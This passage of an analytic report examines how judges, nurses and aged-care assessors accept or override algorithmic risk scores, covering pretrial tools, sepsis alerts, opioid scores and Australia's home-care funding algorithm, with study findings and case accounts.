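The rows are not strictly comparable. In New York, "harsher" includes supervised release, which lets the defendant go home, whereas in the mid-Atlantic city even a low cash bail counts as release. Still, the differences are too large for definitions to explain all of them. If every defendant wants release, the right-hand column shows how often judges side with defendants against the formula. That share is nearly half in Dane County and one in 25 for New Yorkers accused of violent felonies. The left-hand column covers cases in which the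 formula recommends the release the defendant wants and the judge refuses it.

New York's judges may have lawful reasons for some of these refusals. State law requires them to choose the restrictions needed to secure the defendant's return to court, and does not let them detain people for being dangerous. But they must also consider other factors, including whether the alleged crime caused serious harm. Goh and colleagues point out that people facing violent felony charges are, if anything, more likely than others to return to court. Of the people the formula recommended for release and judges released, 92% attended every hearing. The rate might have been slightly lower if judges had released everyone the formula recommended, since they may have kept the less reliable people in jail.

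Judges also rejected recommendations for release more often when the defendant was Black or Hispanic. The formula recommended release for almost identical shares of Black, Hispanic and white people accused of violent felonies (78%, 78% and 77%), but judges followed that advice for 26%, 32% and 43% of them respectively. About half of the gap between Black and white defendants remains after adjusting for other factors, such as criminal history and housing. The formula already includes those two factors, so a judge who marks somebody down for them again counts them twice. Judges in the Bronx followed 72% of the recommendations to release people accused of nonviolent felonies, compared with about 40% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island.

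A defendant's chances also depend on the individual judge. In the RAND study *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that 15% of judges followed recommendations to release less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. A judge's age, previous job and district helped predict how often the judge followed these recommendations, but the factors the researchers could observe left half of the variation unexplained.

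For *Detention or Dissent*, Torres, Vaughn and Williams (2025) observed 330 detention hearings in one New Jersey courtroom that used the PSA. The judges often departed from its recommendations, and they detained most defendants or put them under the strictest form of monitoring, including some whom the PSA rated as lower risk. Prosecutors choose which defendants to bring to these hearings, so the sample probably contains a larger share of worrying cases than an ordinary bail docket.

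### Whether the overrides are any good

A judge who overrides the formula may have information that it lacks. To test whether overrides improve outcomes, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge in the mid-Atlantic city with the formula at the same release rate. For example, they compared a judge who releases 80% of defendants with a policy of releasing the 80% with the lowest scores. If a larger share of the judge's released defendants miss court or face a new arrest than would under that policy, the judge's overrides made things worse. Without matching release rates, a strict judge would look skilful merely for releasing fewer people.

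F includes people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. The city assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges see similar defendants. Lenient judges release people whom strict judges would detain, and the researchers used the behaviour of those people to estimate what the strict judges' detainees would have done. The estimate involves some extrapolation, but several methods gave similar results.

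On average, the overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the formula, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random. The 10% who beat the formula were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they attached more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk people after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

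These results seriously weaken the case for relying on judges to correct the formula, though they measure only missed hearings and new arrests. Those are the only outcomes that judges in this city may lawfully consider, but the law elsewhere may give judges other aims. The comparison also takes each judge's release rate as given, so it cannot show whether a judge is jailing too many people. In the RAND study, which bears on that question, Anwar and colleagues found that the judges who most often followed recommendations to release let out more than three times as many defendants as those who followed them least, with no difference in reoffending.

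### How much the recommendation moves judges

These override rates don't show what judges would have done without the formula. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether New York's judges even looked at the recommendation. The judges followed 96% of the recommendations against releasing people accused of violent felonies, but they probably would have refused to release most of those people anyway, since they also refused release on recognizance to 70% of the people whom the formula recommended for it.

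Dane County's trial randomised whether the judge saw the algorithm's advice, so it can separate the advice's effect from agreement that would have happened anyway. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, calls it the first field trial of its kind. In interim counts from Ben-Michael and colleagues, when the formula recommended release without cash bail, the judge imposed bail anyway in 15% of cases without seeing the advice and 11% after seeing it. When it recommended cash bail, the judge released the defendant without it in 57% of cases without the advice and 48% with it. Overall, seeing the advice reduced decisions harsher than the recommendation by about a quarter and more lenient ones by about a seventh, though the samples are too small to be confident that the two reductions really differ.

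*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results for the whole trial, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Decisions again shifted modestly towards the recommendations. The tool made the court harsher towards defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime. The court released 45% of them without cash bail when it had the PSA, compared with 58% when it did not. Most of the difference came from more of them getting bail of $500 or less.

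But the PSA had no detectable effect on new crimes, missed hearings, days in jail or racial fairness. The researchers' best guess is that the PSA did not sort Dane County's defendants very well, and that bail made little difference to their behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released without bail but behave if they had to pay it.

Utah's judges, who were much harsher to begin with, also changed some decisions when they saw the PSA's recommendations. Without the PSA, they set cash bail for about 80% of the people it would have recommended for release. With it, they did so for 72%, which means they changed their decisions in roughly a tenth of these disagreements. They did not become less willing to release people when the PSA advised against it.

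These trials weaken the claim that officials usually defer to algorithms. The advice influenced the judges, but they kept their own view in most of the cases where they would have disagreed with it. Still, they sometimes deferred, and this mattered for the defendants whose outcomes changed. In Dane County, some defendants who would otherwise have been released without bail were not, because they had a high score. In Utah, the advice spared some defendants from bail, and many others would have avoided it if the judge had followed the advice.

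### Scores as cover

This pattern may arise partly because judges, like child welfare caseworkers, have more to fear from one kind of mistake than from the other. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, the judge may end up in the newspaper, but nobody will know if the judge jails somebody harmless. A recommendation can change this calculation without giving the judge any new information about the defendant.

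Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a policy change in Kentucky to test whether judges use a risk formula only for its predictions. Judges there already had risk scores when, in June 2011, the state began explicitly recommending leniency in cases below a certain score. Lenient bail decisions rose by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off. If judges had cared only about the predictions, the recommendation should have made no difference. Albright argues that a mistake does a judge less harm when the judge has followed a recommendation, and more when the judge has gone against one. An earlier presentation of the work called this "cover," and reported that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score.

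*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. The number of defendants who missed court or committed crimes changed little. Judges probably did not want to free somebody against the formula's recommendation so close to an election, since there is no obvious reason they would find its predictions more persuasive for only a few weeks.

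Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts, and they were fairly open about this. One said the score sometimes served as "a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do," such as setting a bond when the victim wanted the defendant locked up. Judges commonly opened hearings by announcing that a statistically validated assessment guided their decisions. When the score did not suit them, they said they were deciding "despite" it and gave a brief moral assessment of the case.

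Judges' reliance on the score also varied with the time available. One judge liked to know why a defendant had scored high before deciding whether to agree, but admitted that the score was most useful when there was no time to read the file. Another, whom Esthappan calls Judge Garcia, dismissed the high score of a 62-year-old caught with a tenth of a gram of crack because the score reflected a long criminal record. Garcia also thought that scores understated the danger when a defendant had a loaded gun.

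Esthappan concludes that judges used scores selectively to legitimise punitive decisions. The interviews support the claim of selective use better than the claim of punitive intent, since the judge who mentioned victims was using the score to justify leniency. Kentucky's judges did the same, if Albright is right. Interviews also cannot show how often judges use a score this way or whether it changes outcomes. But Esthappan identifies an asymmetry that fits New York and Utah well. Judges may face political consequences for releasing somebody against the formula's advice, but they face none for being harsher than it recommends. A recommendation to release therefore allows a judge to be lenient, but a judge who doesn't want to be can ignore it without political risk.

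### What a defence lawyer adds

The parents in the previous section had nobody to speak for them when a screener decided whether to investigate. A defendant may have a lawyer, who can give the judge facts that the formula leaves out. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports that defence lawyers in Dane County sometimes told the judge how long the defendant had lived in the area and about any job or family there. Wisconsin law requires the judge to consider such ties, but the PSA does not include them. In Virginia, a lawyer could point out that the man with the odd jobs works 25 hours a week, or that he did not refuse an interview, since nobody offered him one.

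Lawyers can also base arguments on the formula's findings. In New York, defence lawyers and prosecutors both receive them before the arraignment. In the Dane County trial, the lawyers saw the PSA whenever the judge did, so some of the PSA's measured effect may have come from the lawyers' arguments rather than from the judge's own reading of the score.

A judge may still order detention when a defense lawyer cites a low risk score. Esthappan watched a public defender ask Judge Garcia to release a client because of such a score. The client faced a felony battery charge involving a gun with an extended magazine. The judge interrupted the lawyer to order detention and explained that the charge outweighed the score.

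In many courts, defendants have no lawyer or get one too late to help. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city generally decide from the pretrial report before they hear from anybody, then announce the decision to a defendant who appears by video from jail. In three of the four courts that Esthappan studied, judges said that a shortage of public defenders often left defendants without a lawyer. One judge worried that these defendants were not getting a fair result, but could not give them legal advice from the bench.

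Utah's judges make pretrial release decisions on paper, without hearing the defendant's side. They have the charges, any criminal history they look up, sometimes the PSA, and a paragraph or two from a police officer, usually the one who made the arrest. In the half of cases where the judge did not see the PSA, Utah's judges set cash bail for 80% of the people it would have recommended for release, while Dane County's judge, who held hearings with defence lawyers, did so for 15%. The two places have different laws and different rules for turning PSA scores into recommendations, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the lawyers. A trial that randomly assigned lawyers to bail hearings, with and without the score, would show how much of the gap is due to them.

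## Hospital alerts, nursing protocols and opioid risk scores

Utah's judges set bail without meeting the defendant, but nurses usually see their patients and can notice things the software misses. However, nurses work under doctors, senior colleagues and written protocols, so they often need permission to act on what they notice.

### From a sepsis score to an order

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Early treatment saves lives, so many American hospitals use software to watch for it. One such program is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic, a company that sells electronic medical records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report that 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025. More than 100 health care organisations were still using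 the first.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the second version works. Every 15 minutes, it uses the patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and a score above it triggers an alert.

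The alert means only that the patient may be developing sepsis. The hospital's protocol sets out tasks to follow it, such as taking blood or starting intravenous fluids, and the charge nurse, who runs the shift, may tell a colleague to do them. A doctor can cancel or change the treatment. The hospital's rules determine whether a nurse can hold off while questioning it, but nurses and managers do not always agree on what those rules are.

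### Two nurses who doubted the alert

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis. She was sure it was wrong, because she thought the algorithm had not taken the patient's leukaemia into account. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, she says she had to follow the sepsis protocol unless a doctor approved an override, and could face discipline if she overrode it and was wrong. She drew blood for the test, although this could expose the patient to infection and add to his costs, and the result was negative.

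UC Davis described the rules differently, telling the Journal that it recommends but does not require a blood draw after a sepsis alert. It said it disciplines nurses for overriding an algorithm only if they do something "blatantly against standards of care," and that a nurse with strong doubts should use clinical judgement and contact the doctor. In both accounts, the nurse goes to a doctor, but the accounts differ on what a nurse risks by refusing. Even if the hospital described its policy correctly, a nurse who expects punishment is likely to comply.

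Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Henderson, Nevada, refused an order to give a patient intravenous fluids after a sepsis alert, according to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. The patient, an elderly woman, had arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The protocol required fluids, and the charge nurse told Hart to start them. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her kidneys could not cope with the extra fluid, which could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to do it anyway. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

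Neither Beebe nor Hart showed automation bias, since both thought that following the alert was a mistake. Beebe felt pressure from the protocol and the possibility of discipline, while Hart felt it from a senior colleague, the charge nurse, who was following a protocol. The charge nurse may have trusted the software too much, but may also have wanted to avoid blame for departing from the protocol. Hart prevailed partly because a doctor happened to be within earshot.

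These are the nurses' own accounts, and Hart's hospital would not comment on the case. Hart relied on a catheter he could see and Beebe on a diagnosis she knew about, rather than on anything the patient said. Both were trying to protect a patient when they disputed a protocol, but the patient might have agreed with either the nurse or the protocol.

Beebe's experience may be fairly common. National Nurses United, a union that has campaigned against hospitals' use of AI, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses. According to Becker's Hospital Review, 24% said AI had prompted them to make care or staffing choices they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of those roughly 250 nurses, 17% could override the algorithm themselves, 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% could not override it. The union has a stake in the result, and Beebe is a representative of its California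 affiliate. The survey also relies on nurses' own judgments of their patients' interests, some of which may have been wrong.

Some nurses may trust the software too much. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at a hospital in Lansing, Michigan, has noticed that newer ones often believe the algorithm over their own observations. This resembles the finding from Allegheny County that junior screeners followed the score slightly more closely than senior ones.

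### How often the alerts are wrong

Even a fairly good sepsis model produces mostly false alerts, because few patients develop sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, without showing the scores to staff. At an alert threshold of 25, the model flagged 62% of sepsis cases and produced no alert for 87.6% of the other patients.

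Out of every 1,000 patients, about 33 developed sepsis, and the model flagged 20 of them. It also flagged about 120 of the 967 who did not, so only one in seven of the patients it flagged developed sepsis.

A nurse who assumed that every alert was false would therefore be right about six times out of seven, but would dismiss the warning for 20 people who were developing sepsis. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, between 7% and 12% of sepsis patients died in hospital. When the model detected a case, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians ordered a test or drug that suggested they had recognised it.

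Beebe's negative test therefore does not show that the protocol was unreasonable. A blood test is a fairly cheap way to find the one patient in seven who is actually ill, and a hospital could sensibly require it even when the nurse has doubts. Giving fluids to a dialysis patient over a nurse's objection is much harder to defend, because the fluids could be dangerous.

The model's accuracy also varies between hospitals. Wong and colleagues examined 227,091 patient visits and set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% under the first version. These thresholds ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that uses another's threshold may get far more or far fewer alerts than it expects.

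These figures count each patient once, but nurses may see several alerts for the same person. When Tuttle and colleagues checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, they found 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting further alerts for eight hours after the first made the model's predictions barely better than chance, probably because early false alarms caused later, correct ones to be muted. They tested the general version of the model, and a version adjusted to local patients would probably do better.

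Frequent false alarms also take nurses away from other patients. Speaking to Scientific American, Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimated that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy still required bedside staff to check every alert, even if that meant leaving patients they knew to be at high risk.

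### A warning system built on nurses' worry

Nurses who are uneasy about a patient often change what they do before they can explain why. They may check vital signs more often, including in the middle of the night, or note that the patient "seems off." Doctors can miss these signs of concern. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, a trial protocol, explains that doctors often move between units and may not have time to read the nurses' notes.

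The CONCERN system looks for these patterns in nurses' records and rates each patient's risk every hour as green, yellow or red. A year-long trial randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two health systems to work with or without it. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* reports that the trial covered 60,893 hospital stays.

Casey (2025) reports in *How AI Uses Nurses' Expertise to Detect Patient Deterioration Earlier in Hospitals* that patients in units with CONCERN had a 35.6% lower risk of death, a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis and 11.2% shorter stays. Their risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care was 24.9% higher, which Casey attributes to staff responding sooner. The lower risk of death makes that explanation plausible.

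This is much stronger evidence than two nurses' stories, and it shows that a hospital algorithm can save lives while relying on nurses' judgement. The design probably helped. Clinicians could click on the rating for details but didn't have to stop work to acknowledge an alert, as Kelly Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins, explains in UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*. But the trial compared CONCERN with usual care, not with a version that triggered compulsory tasks, so it cannot show how much the absence of a protocol mattered.

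Gleason also warns that nurses' charting habits vary, even within a unit, and that nurses on a busy shift may record vital signs late. If nurses learn that extra charting raises a patient's rating, they may chart more to get a doctor's attention. That could make the system less accurate, or it could give nurses another way to express concern.

A patient's complaint can affect the rating only if somebody acts on it. Gleason notes that the extra checks may begin when a relative rushes out to say that something is wrong. David Albers helped develop CONCERN partly because of the death in 1997 of a mentor, the jazz drummer Tony Williams. Williams had complained of chest pain in hospital after routine surgery, and nobody escalated his care.

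### When a patient refuses treatment

Hart's patient had a clearer legal right to stop the fluids than Hart did. A sepsis alert does not change the law on consent to treatment. In the United States, adults who can understand the decision may refuse treatment, even if they will die without it. The Supreme Court assumed in *Cruzan* (1990) that the Constitution protects such a refusal, and Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people, requires hospitals to respect it. Australian common law gives competent adults a similar right. If a patient cannot understand the choice, because of delirium, for example, a relative or other representative usually decides, and doctors can often treat an emergency without waiting for consent.

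For a refusal to be informed, staff should explain what the treatment is for and what could happen without it. They then record the refusal in the patient's chart. Medicare's quality measure for sepsis care, SEP-1, excludes patients whose charts show in time that they or their representatives refused blood tests, fluids or antibiotics. Because of this exclusion, respecting a refusal doesn't lower the hospital's score, but the score also doesn't measure how often patients refuse or how hard staff try to change their minds.

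The right is of little use to patients who don't know they have a choice. Beebe's patient might have declined the blood test if he had known that his nurse thought it unnecessary, but a nurse who fears discipline has a reason not to tell him.

### Patients who object to bed alarms

Disputes over fall precautions give better evidence of what happens when a patient does object. Hospital staff fill in a form that rates the patient's risk of falling and lists possible precautions. One is an alarm, usually a pressure pad on the bed or chair, that sounds when the patient starts to get up. *Mobilisation Alarm Use in Hospitals and Alignment With Person-Centred Practice* (Stephen, Pu and colleagues, 2025) found that staff tended to treat an alarm listed on the form as mandatory.

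Researchers spoke to 451 nurses, 82 allied health staff such as physiotherapists, and 18 falls managers from 36 Australian wards that used many alarms. Staff knew that patients often disliked the alarms. One woman called hers the "dobber," Australian slang for an informer. On another ward, when patients asked a nurse to turn the alarm off because it disturbed their sleep, staff answered, "no, it's for your safety." A nurse elsewhere admitted, "We just trick them, we put it under the sheet."

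The researchers conclude that staff often overrode patients' choices, though they did not count how often. Patients sometimes prevailed. On one ward, staff removed floor alarms because people were jumping over them. One patient disliked his alarm but came to accept it after staff explained it. A falls manager said the hospital probably had no formal process for discussing alarms with patients or families.

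Some of these patients could not have made an informed choice. Many people with alarms are confused or have dementia, and may not remember that they need help to walk. But one ward manager complained that staff had to keep alarms on patients who were switching them off, which the manager took as a sign that they understood what the alarms were for.

Staff also feared blame. One nurse worried about losing her registration if a patient without an alarm fell and the case went to a coroner. A ward manager had staff put alarms on patients who were going to fall anyway, because the first question at the review would be why there had been no alarm. On another ward, only the manager or a deputy could decide to remove an alarm. Allegheny County's screeners face a similar restriction when they want to close a high-risk report.

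Staff probably have reasons besides fear for using alarms. *Perceived knowledge and attitudes toward fall prevention among nurses and healthcare assistants* found that 93% of survey respondents supported activating alarms for every high-risk patient where they were available. Families often want alarms too.

*How Staff, Patients, Residents and Families Perceive Mobilisation Alarms for Preventing Falls* (Stephen, Pu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies, found less fear of liability in care homes than in hospitals. Some care homes had policies that discouraged alarms, so staff did not have to fear blame when a resident without one fell. In homes that involved residents and families in the decision, falls were described as "less important than taking people's freedom away." Hospital patients felt they had to comply because they thought alarms were hospital policy. A study of 57 American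 hospitals in the same review found alarms on 36% of patients, and alarm use depended more on a unit's customs than on the patient's risk factors.

The case for overriding patients would be stronger if alarms clearly prevented falls. In *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) randomised 18 Australian wards to reduce or eliminate alarms. Hospital representatives had decided in advance that alarms would justify their costs only if they prevented at least 2 falls per 1,000 patient days.

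Wards that reduced alarms had an estimated 0.22 more falls per 1,000 patient days, with an upper statistical limit just under 2. For wards told to eliminate alarms, the estimate was 0.9 and the limit was 3.68, so the researchers could not rule out a worthwhile benefit from keeping some. Patients on those wards reported less disturbed sleep. Many wards missed their targets in some months, which makes the comparison less clear. Still, the trial suggests that hospitals with many alarms can remove some without causing many more falls. It seems reasonable to start with patients who understand the risk and object to the alarms.

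### Opioid risk scores

Opioid risk scores give staff a reason to withhold a treatment that patients in pain often want. American states keep databases of prescriptions for controlled drugs, including opioid painkillers. NarxCare, a Bamboo Health product, uses this information to give doctors and pharmacists separate scores for each patient for narcotics, sedatives and stimulants, and an overdose risk score from 0 to 999. According to the company, five of the six largest American pharmacy chains used NarxCare in 2023.

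In August 2022, Elizabeth Amirault was waiting for a scan before a hip replacement at a hospital in Fort Wayne, Indiana, and told a nurse practitioner that she was in severe pain. She recalls in KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* that he replied, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics." She had never heard of the score. She later concluded that "being sick and having a bunch of surgeries and different doctors" had counted against her.

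NarxCare's overdose formula includes the number of doctors who prescribed controlled drugs to a patient, the number of pharmacies that supplied them, and the doses. On these measures, somebody who visits several doctors to collect extra pills can look much like somebody with several illnesses.

A 2021 WIRED article archived by the AI Incident Database describes a woman called Kathryn whose medical practice dismissed her after she received a high opioid risk score. Her only other doctor was a psychiatrist, who prescribed a sedative for post-traumatic stress disorder. Combining sedatives with opioids increases the risk of overdose, but she eventually found another possible explanation for the score. Vets had prescribed opioids and sedatives for her dogs, and the prescription database listed them under her name. A doctor could have checked whether the prescriptions were for her by asking her.

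Amirault's case is different because the score did not contradict what she said. She described her pain and the score summarised her prescriptions, so she could have been both in severe pain and at high risk. The score gave the nurse practitioner a reason to refuse even if he believed her completely, as he may have done. If so, he did not show the unfair disbelief that philosophers call testimonial injustice.

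Prescribers have reason to worry about overdose. Drug overdoses killed 106,699 people in the United States in 2021, and most of the deaths involved an opioid. Patients can also misjudge their own risk. In *Naloxone?*, 16 of 29 patients rated their overdose risk lower than pharmacists did. But the pharmacists based their ratings on counts of risk factors, before anyone knew which patients would overdose.

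The evidence that NarxCare's scores improve these decisions is weak. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (McElfresh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found three public studies of the overdose score, all using patients from Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. The score was somewhat predictive, about as good as simpler checklists of warning signs. Nobody had tested whether using it reduced overdoses or harmed patients who needed pain relief. The Veterans Health Administration's tool, STORM, shows clinicians the factors behind a patient's score and suggests ways to reduce the risk. Researchers have evaluated its effects in randomised studies.

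Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, tried to rebuild NarxCare's overdose model from documentation by Bamboo, the company behind it. Bamboo reported a precision of 0.75, meaning that three quarters of the people its model flagged were true cases. The rebuilt models had a precision between 0.01 and 0.32. The gap does not prove Bamboo's figure wrong, because its model predicted overdose deaths, while the researchers had to predict treatment for opioid addiction or diagnoses of opioid-related harm instead. Bamboo may also use steps it has not published.

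In a HealthPartners Institute study, Epic's separate opioid risk score had flagged as high risk only 185 of the 2,362 patients who had an overdose or a diagnosis of opioid addiction, according to Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has 'Too Many False Alarms'*. A clinician who relied on a low score would therefore miss many people in danger.

Bamboo Health says that prescribing decisions remain with the provider and that nobody should lose medication solely because of NarxCare. But its guidance has been inconsistent. McElfresh and colleagues found that marketing material described the overdose score as a way of "raising awareness," not a basis for clinical decisions, while user guides recommended specific actions for certain score ranges.

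Prescribers also have to consider how their decisions will look to the authorities, because law enforcement agencies can use prescription data to investigate them. In 2016 officers raided the office of Lesly Pompy, a pain specialist in Michigan, who later lost his medical licence. A jury acquitted him of all charges in 2023, and he told KFF Health News that he believed data systems had played a part in the case. A doctor who knows of such cases may refuse a high-scoring patient for self-protection. Andrew Kolodny, a prominent critic of opioid prescribing, argues in UNC Media Hub's *Pain Patients Cry For Help Amid Opioid Crisis* that prescriptions have fallen nationally because doctors have realised they were prescribing too much, not because they fear the authorities. Both motives could affect the same doctor, and a refusal would look the same to the patient either way.

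Nobody knows how often NarxCare changes a decision. Patients' accounts show that some clinicians cite it when they refuse to prescribe, but people who lose their medication are more likely to tell a reporter than people who keep it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, has warned that some practices have dismissed patients because of prescription data, which could leave their pain untreated.

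The law gives less help to patients seeking opioids than to patients who want to refuse treatment. Medicare's rule on refusal does not entitle anyone to demand treatment that staff consider unnecessary or inappropriate. The default also works against patients seeking opioids, since a sepsis protocol goes ahead unless somebody stops it, while a patient gets opioids only if a prescriber writes the prescription and a pharmacist fills it. If either refuses, the patient can try another doctor or pharmacy, but that adds another name to the patient's record and may raise the risk score.

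## Home care assessments in Australia and Arkansas

Older Australians who want public money for care at home all go through the same assessment, so they cannot look elsewhere, as a patient refused opioids by one doctor can. Since 1 November 2025, software called the Integrated Assessment Tool has set their level of funding. Neither the assessor who visits nor the official who approves the level can change it, even if they think it is wrong.

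### From the home visit to the funding level

The government pays organisations to carry out the assessments under five-year contracts. In October 2025, about 113,150 people were waiting for one, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days, according to the Australian National Audit Office's page *Aged Care Single Assessment System*.

During the visit, the assessor asks about the person's health and daily life and enters the answers into the tool. It includes 11 established clinical tests, and the assessor uses whichever ones apply. Emails and briefing notes that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law explain what happens next. The algorithm works in three steps:

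1. It rates what the person can and cannot do.
2. It considers how well the help they already have meets their needs.
3. It adjusts for "compounding factors," which make one person's care more complicated than that of somebody with similar abilities and similar help.

The result is one of eight levels of ongoing funding under the Support at Home program, a place in a more basic scheme, or no ongoing support. A separate algorithm decides the person's priority. The tool follows fixed rules based partly on expert opinion. According to Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*, experts used people's answers to the assessment to estimate how much support those people would need.

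The assessor then works out a support plan with the person and sends the file to an assessment delegate, normally someone else, who makes the formal decision. But the Aged Care Rules 2025 define each level so tightly that the delegate can lawfully approve only the one the algorithm produced. The delegate's screen still has a pencil icon for editing the level and a menu of reasons for doing so. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 10* tells delegates not to use the icon to raise or lower anyone's level of ongoing home support. Delegates can still use overrides for short-term help, such as end-of-life care, and for a move into residential care.

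*End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, a petition on Change.org, describes the author's partner, who has a brain tumour and needs physiotherapy to keep walking. The partner was on level 3 of 4 under the old system. A reassessment put them on level 3 of 8, and the couple's pension does not cover the difference. This is one family's account in a campaign document, but it illustrates that a dispute may have little to do with anyone's honesty, since the assessor could have believed everything the couple said and still had to record level 3.

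### How the override disappeared

Assessors did not expect this, because they had been told in guidance in May 2025, and again in training, that they would be able to override the algorithm. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials told a Senate inquiry in April 2026 that the government had decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, which came out in May 2024. If both dates are right, assessors spent months training to use an override that the government had already decided to remove.

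The released emails show officials settling the details only weeks before the launch. On 14 October 2025 they circulated a list of points about overrides. On 19 October they were still exchanging example scenarios, and one official thought that some draft instructions had an "authority issue." The new manual was due out on 31 October, the day before the system started. The petition's author says other released emails show that three days before the launch, the department warned the aged care minister, Sam Rae, about the missing override.

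The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing presented the new manual as a clarification in notes it prepared for phone calls to the assessment organisations. Officials also drafted answers to likely questions. One question began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement." Another was whether assessors could override the result for Indigenous Australians. The answer was no, though assessors could choose culturally appropriate tests where these existed.

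The override button still worked, so the department planned to monitor its use. Officials would raise any improper overrides with the assessors' employers as part of contract management, while taking a "supportive and educational approach." An assessor who pressed the button anyway would therefore create a problem for an employer that depended on the department for its contract.

HelloCare (2026) reports that Lynda Henderson, a consultant from the working group behind the tool's design, considers the finished system a fundamental betrayal of what the group intended.

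### Complaints and reviews

People who disagree with their level have 28 days to ask the department to review it. According to *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by the opposition politician David Batt, officials told a Senate hearing that they had received 989 such requests in the five months after the launch, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the previous system. Batt describes this as a fivefold increase, but the monthly rate rose more than that, from about 14 requests to nearly 200.

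Some of that increase might have followed any big reform, since people were comparing their new level with what they had before or expected to get. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, and if they kept up that pace, about one result in 85 led to a request for review. That rate is a poor guide to how many people were unhappy, because somebody who needs home care may not have the energy to ask for a review.

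Aged Care Guide gives the outcomes of 541 reviews that had finished by around the middle of 2026.

| Outcome | Reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 | 24% |
| Decision upheld | 92 | 17% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 40% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 19% |

These numbers are useful because they cover objections made by the affected person or someone acting for them, which studies of screeners and judges rarely record. The department changed or set aside the original decision in 59% of the cases it decided on the merits, and in 24% of all finished requests.

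The gap between those two percentages depends on what happened to the people in the bottom half of the table. Some who withdrew may have got what they wanted another way, and others may have given up. Many of the 102 without standing may have been relatives, because only the older person or a registered supporter can ask for a review. The 59% is also not the tool's error rate, since people with a strong case are more likely to ask for a review.

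Review officials presumably have to apply the same rules as the delegates. If so, many of the 132 changes made on review probably came from correcting an answer or adding evidence rather than from overruling the algorithm. Someone whose answers were all accurate, but whose needs the formula captures badly, would have had much less to gain from asking for a review.

People with unusual conditions are the most likely to be in that position. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr described a person with motor neurone disease, which progressively weakens the muscles, who asked for more support and was offered less. A clinician would know that such a person will soon need more help, but a formula based mainly on what people can do today may not take that into account.

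### The department's case

The department's main argument is that people with similar needs should get the same funding, whoever assesses them. Aged care money is limited, so a generous assessor in one town leaves less for people elsewhere. The Virginia pretrial officers who could not agree on what counted as a job show the inconsistency that worries the department. They all used the same formula, though, so they also show the limits of its solution. An algorithm guarantees the same funding level for the same answers, but two assessors can still answer differently about the same person.

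Rae has also argued that restoring overrides would cost A$6 billion to A$11 billion and lead to longer waits of "around five months." Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reports both claims and calls them unsubstantiated. A cost that high would probably mean assessors raising the funding of many people, yet Rae also said that the tool fails to capture the needs of only a "small number of people." Both statements can be true if assessors would often raise funding levels that were already correct. Otherwise, the cost estimate is a reason to suspect that the tool gives many people too little.

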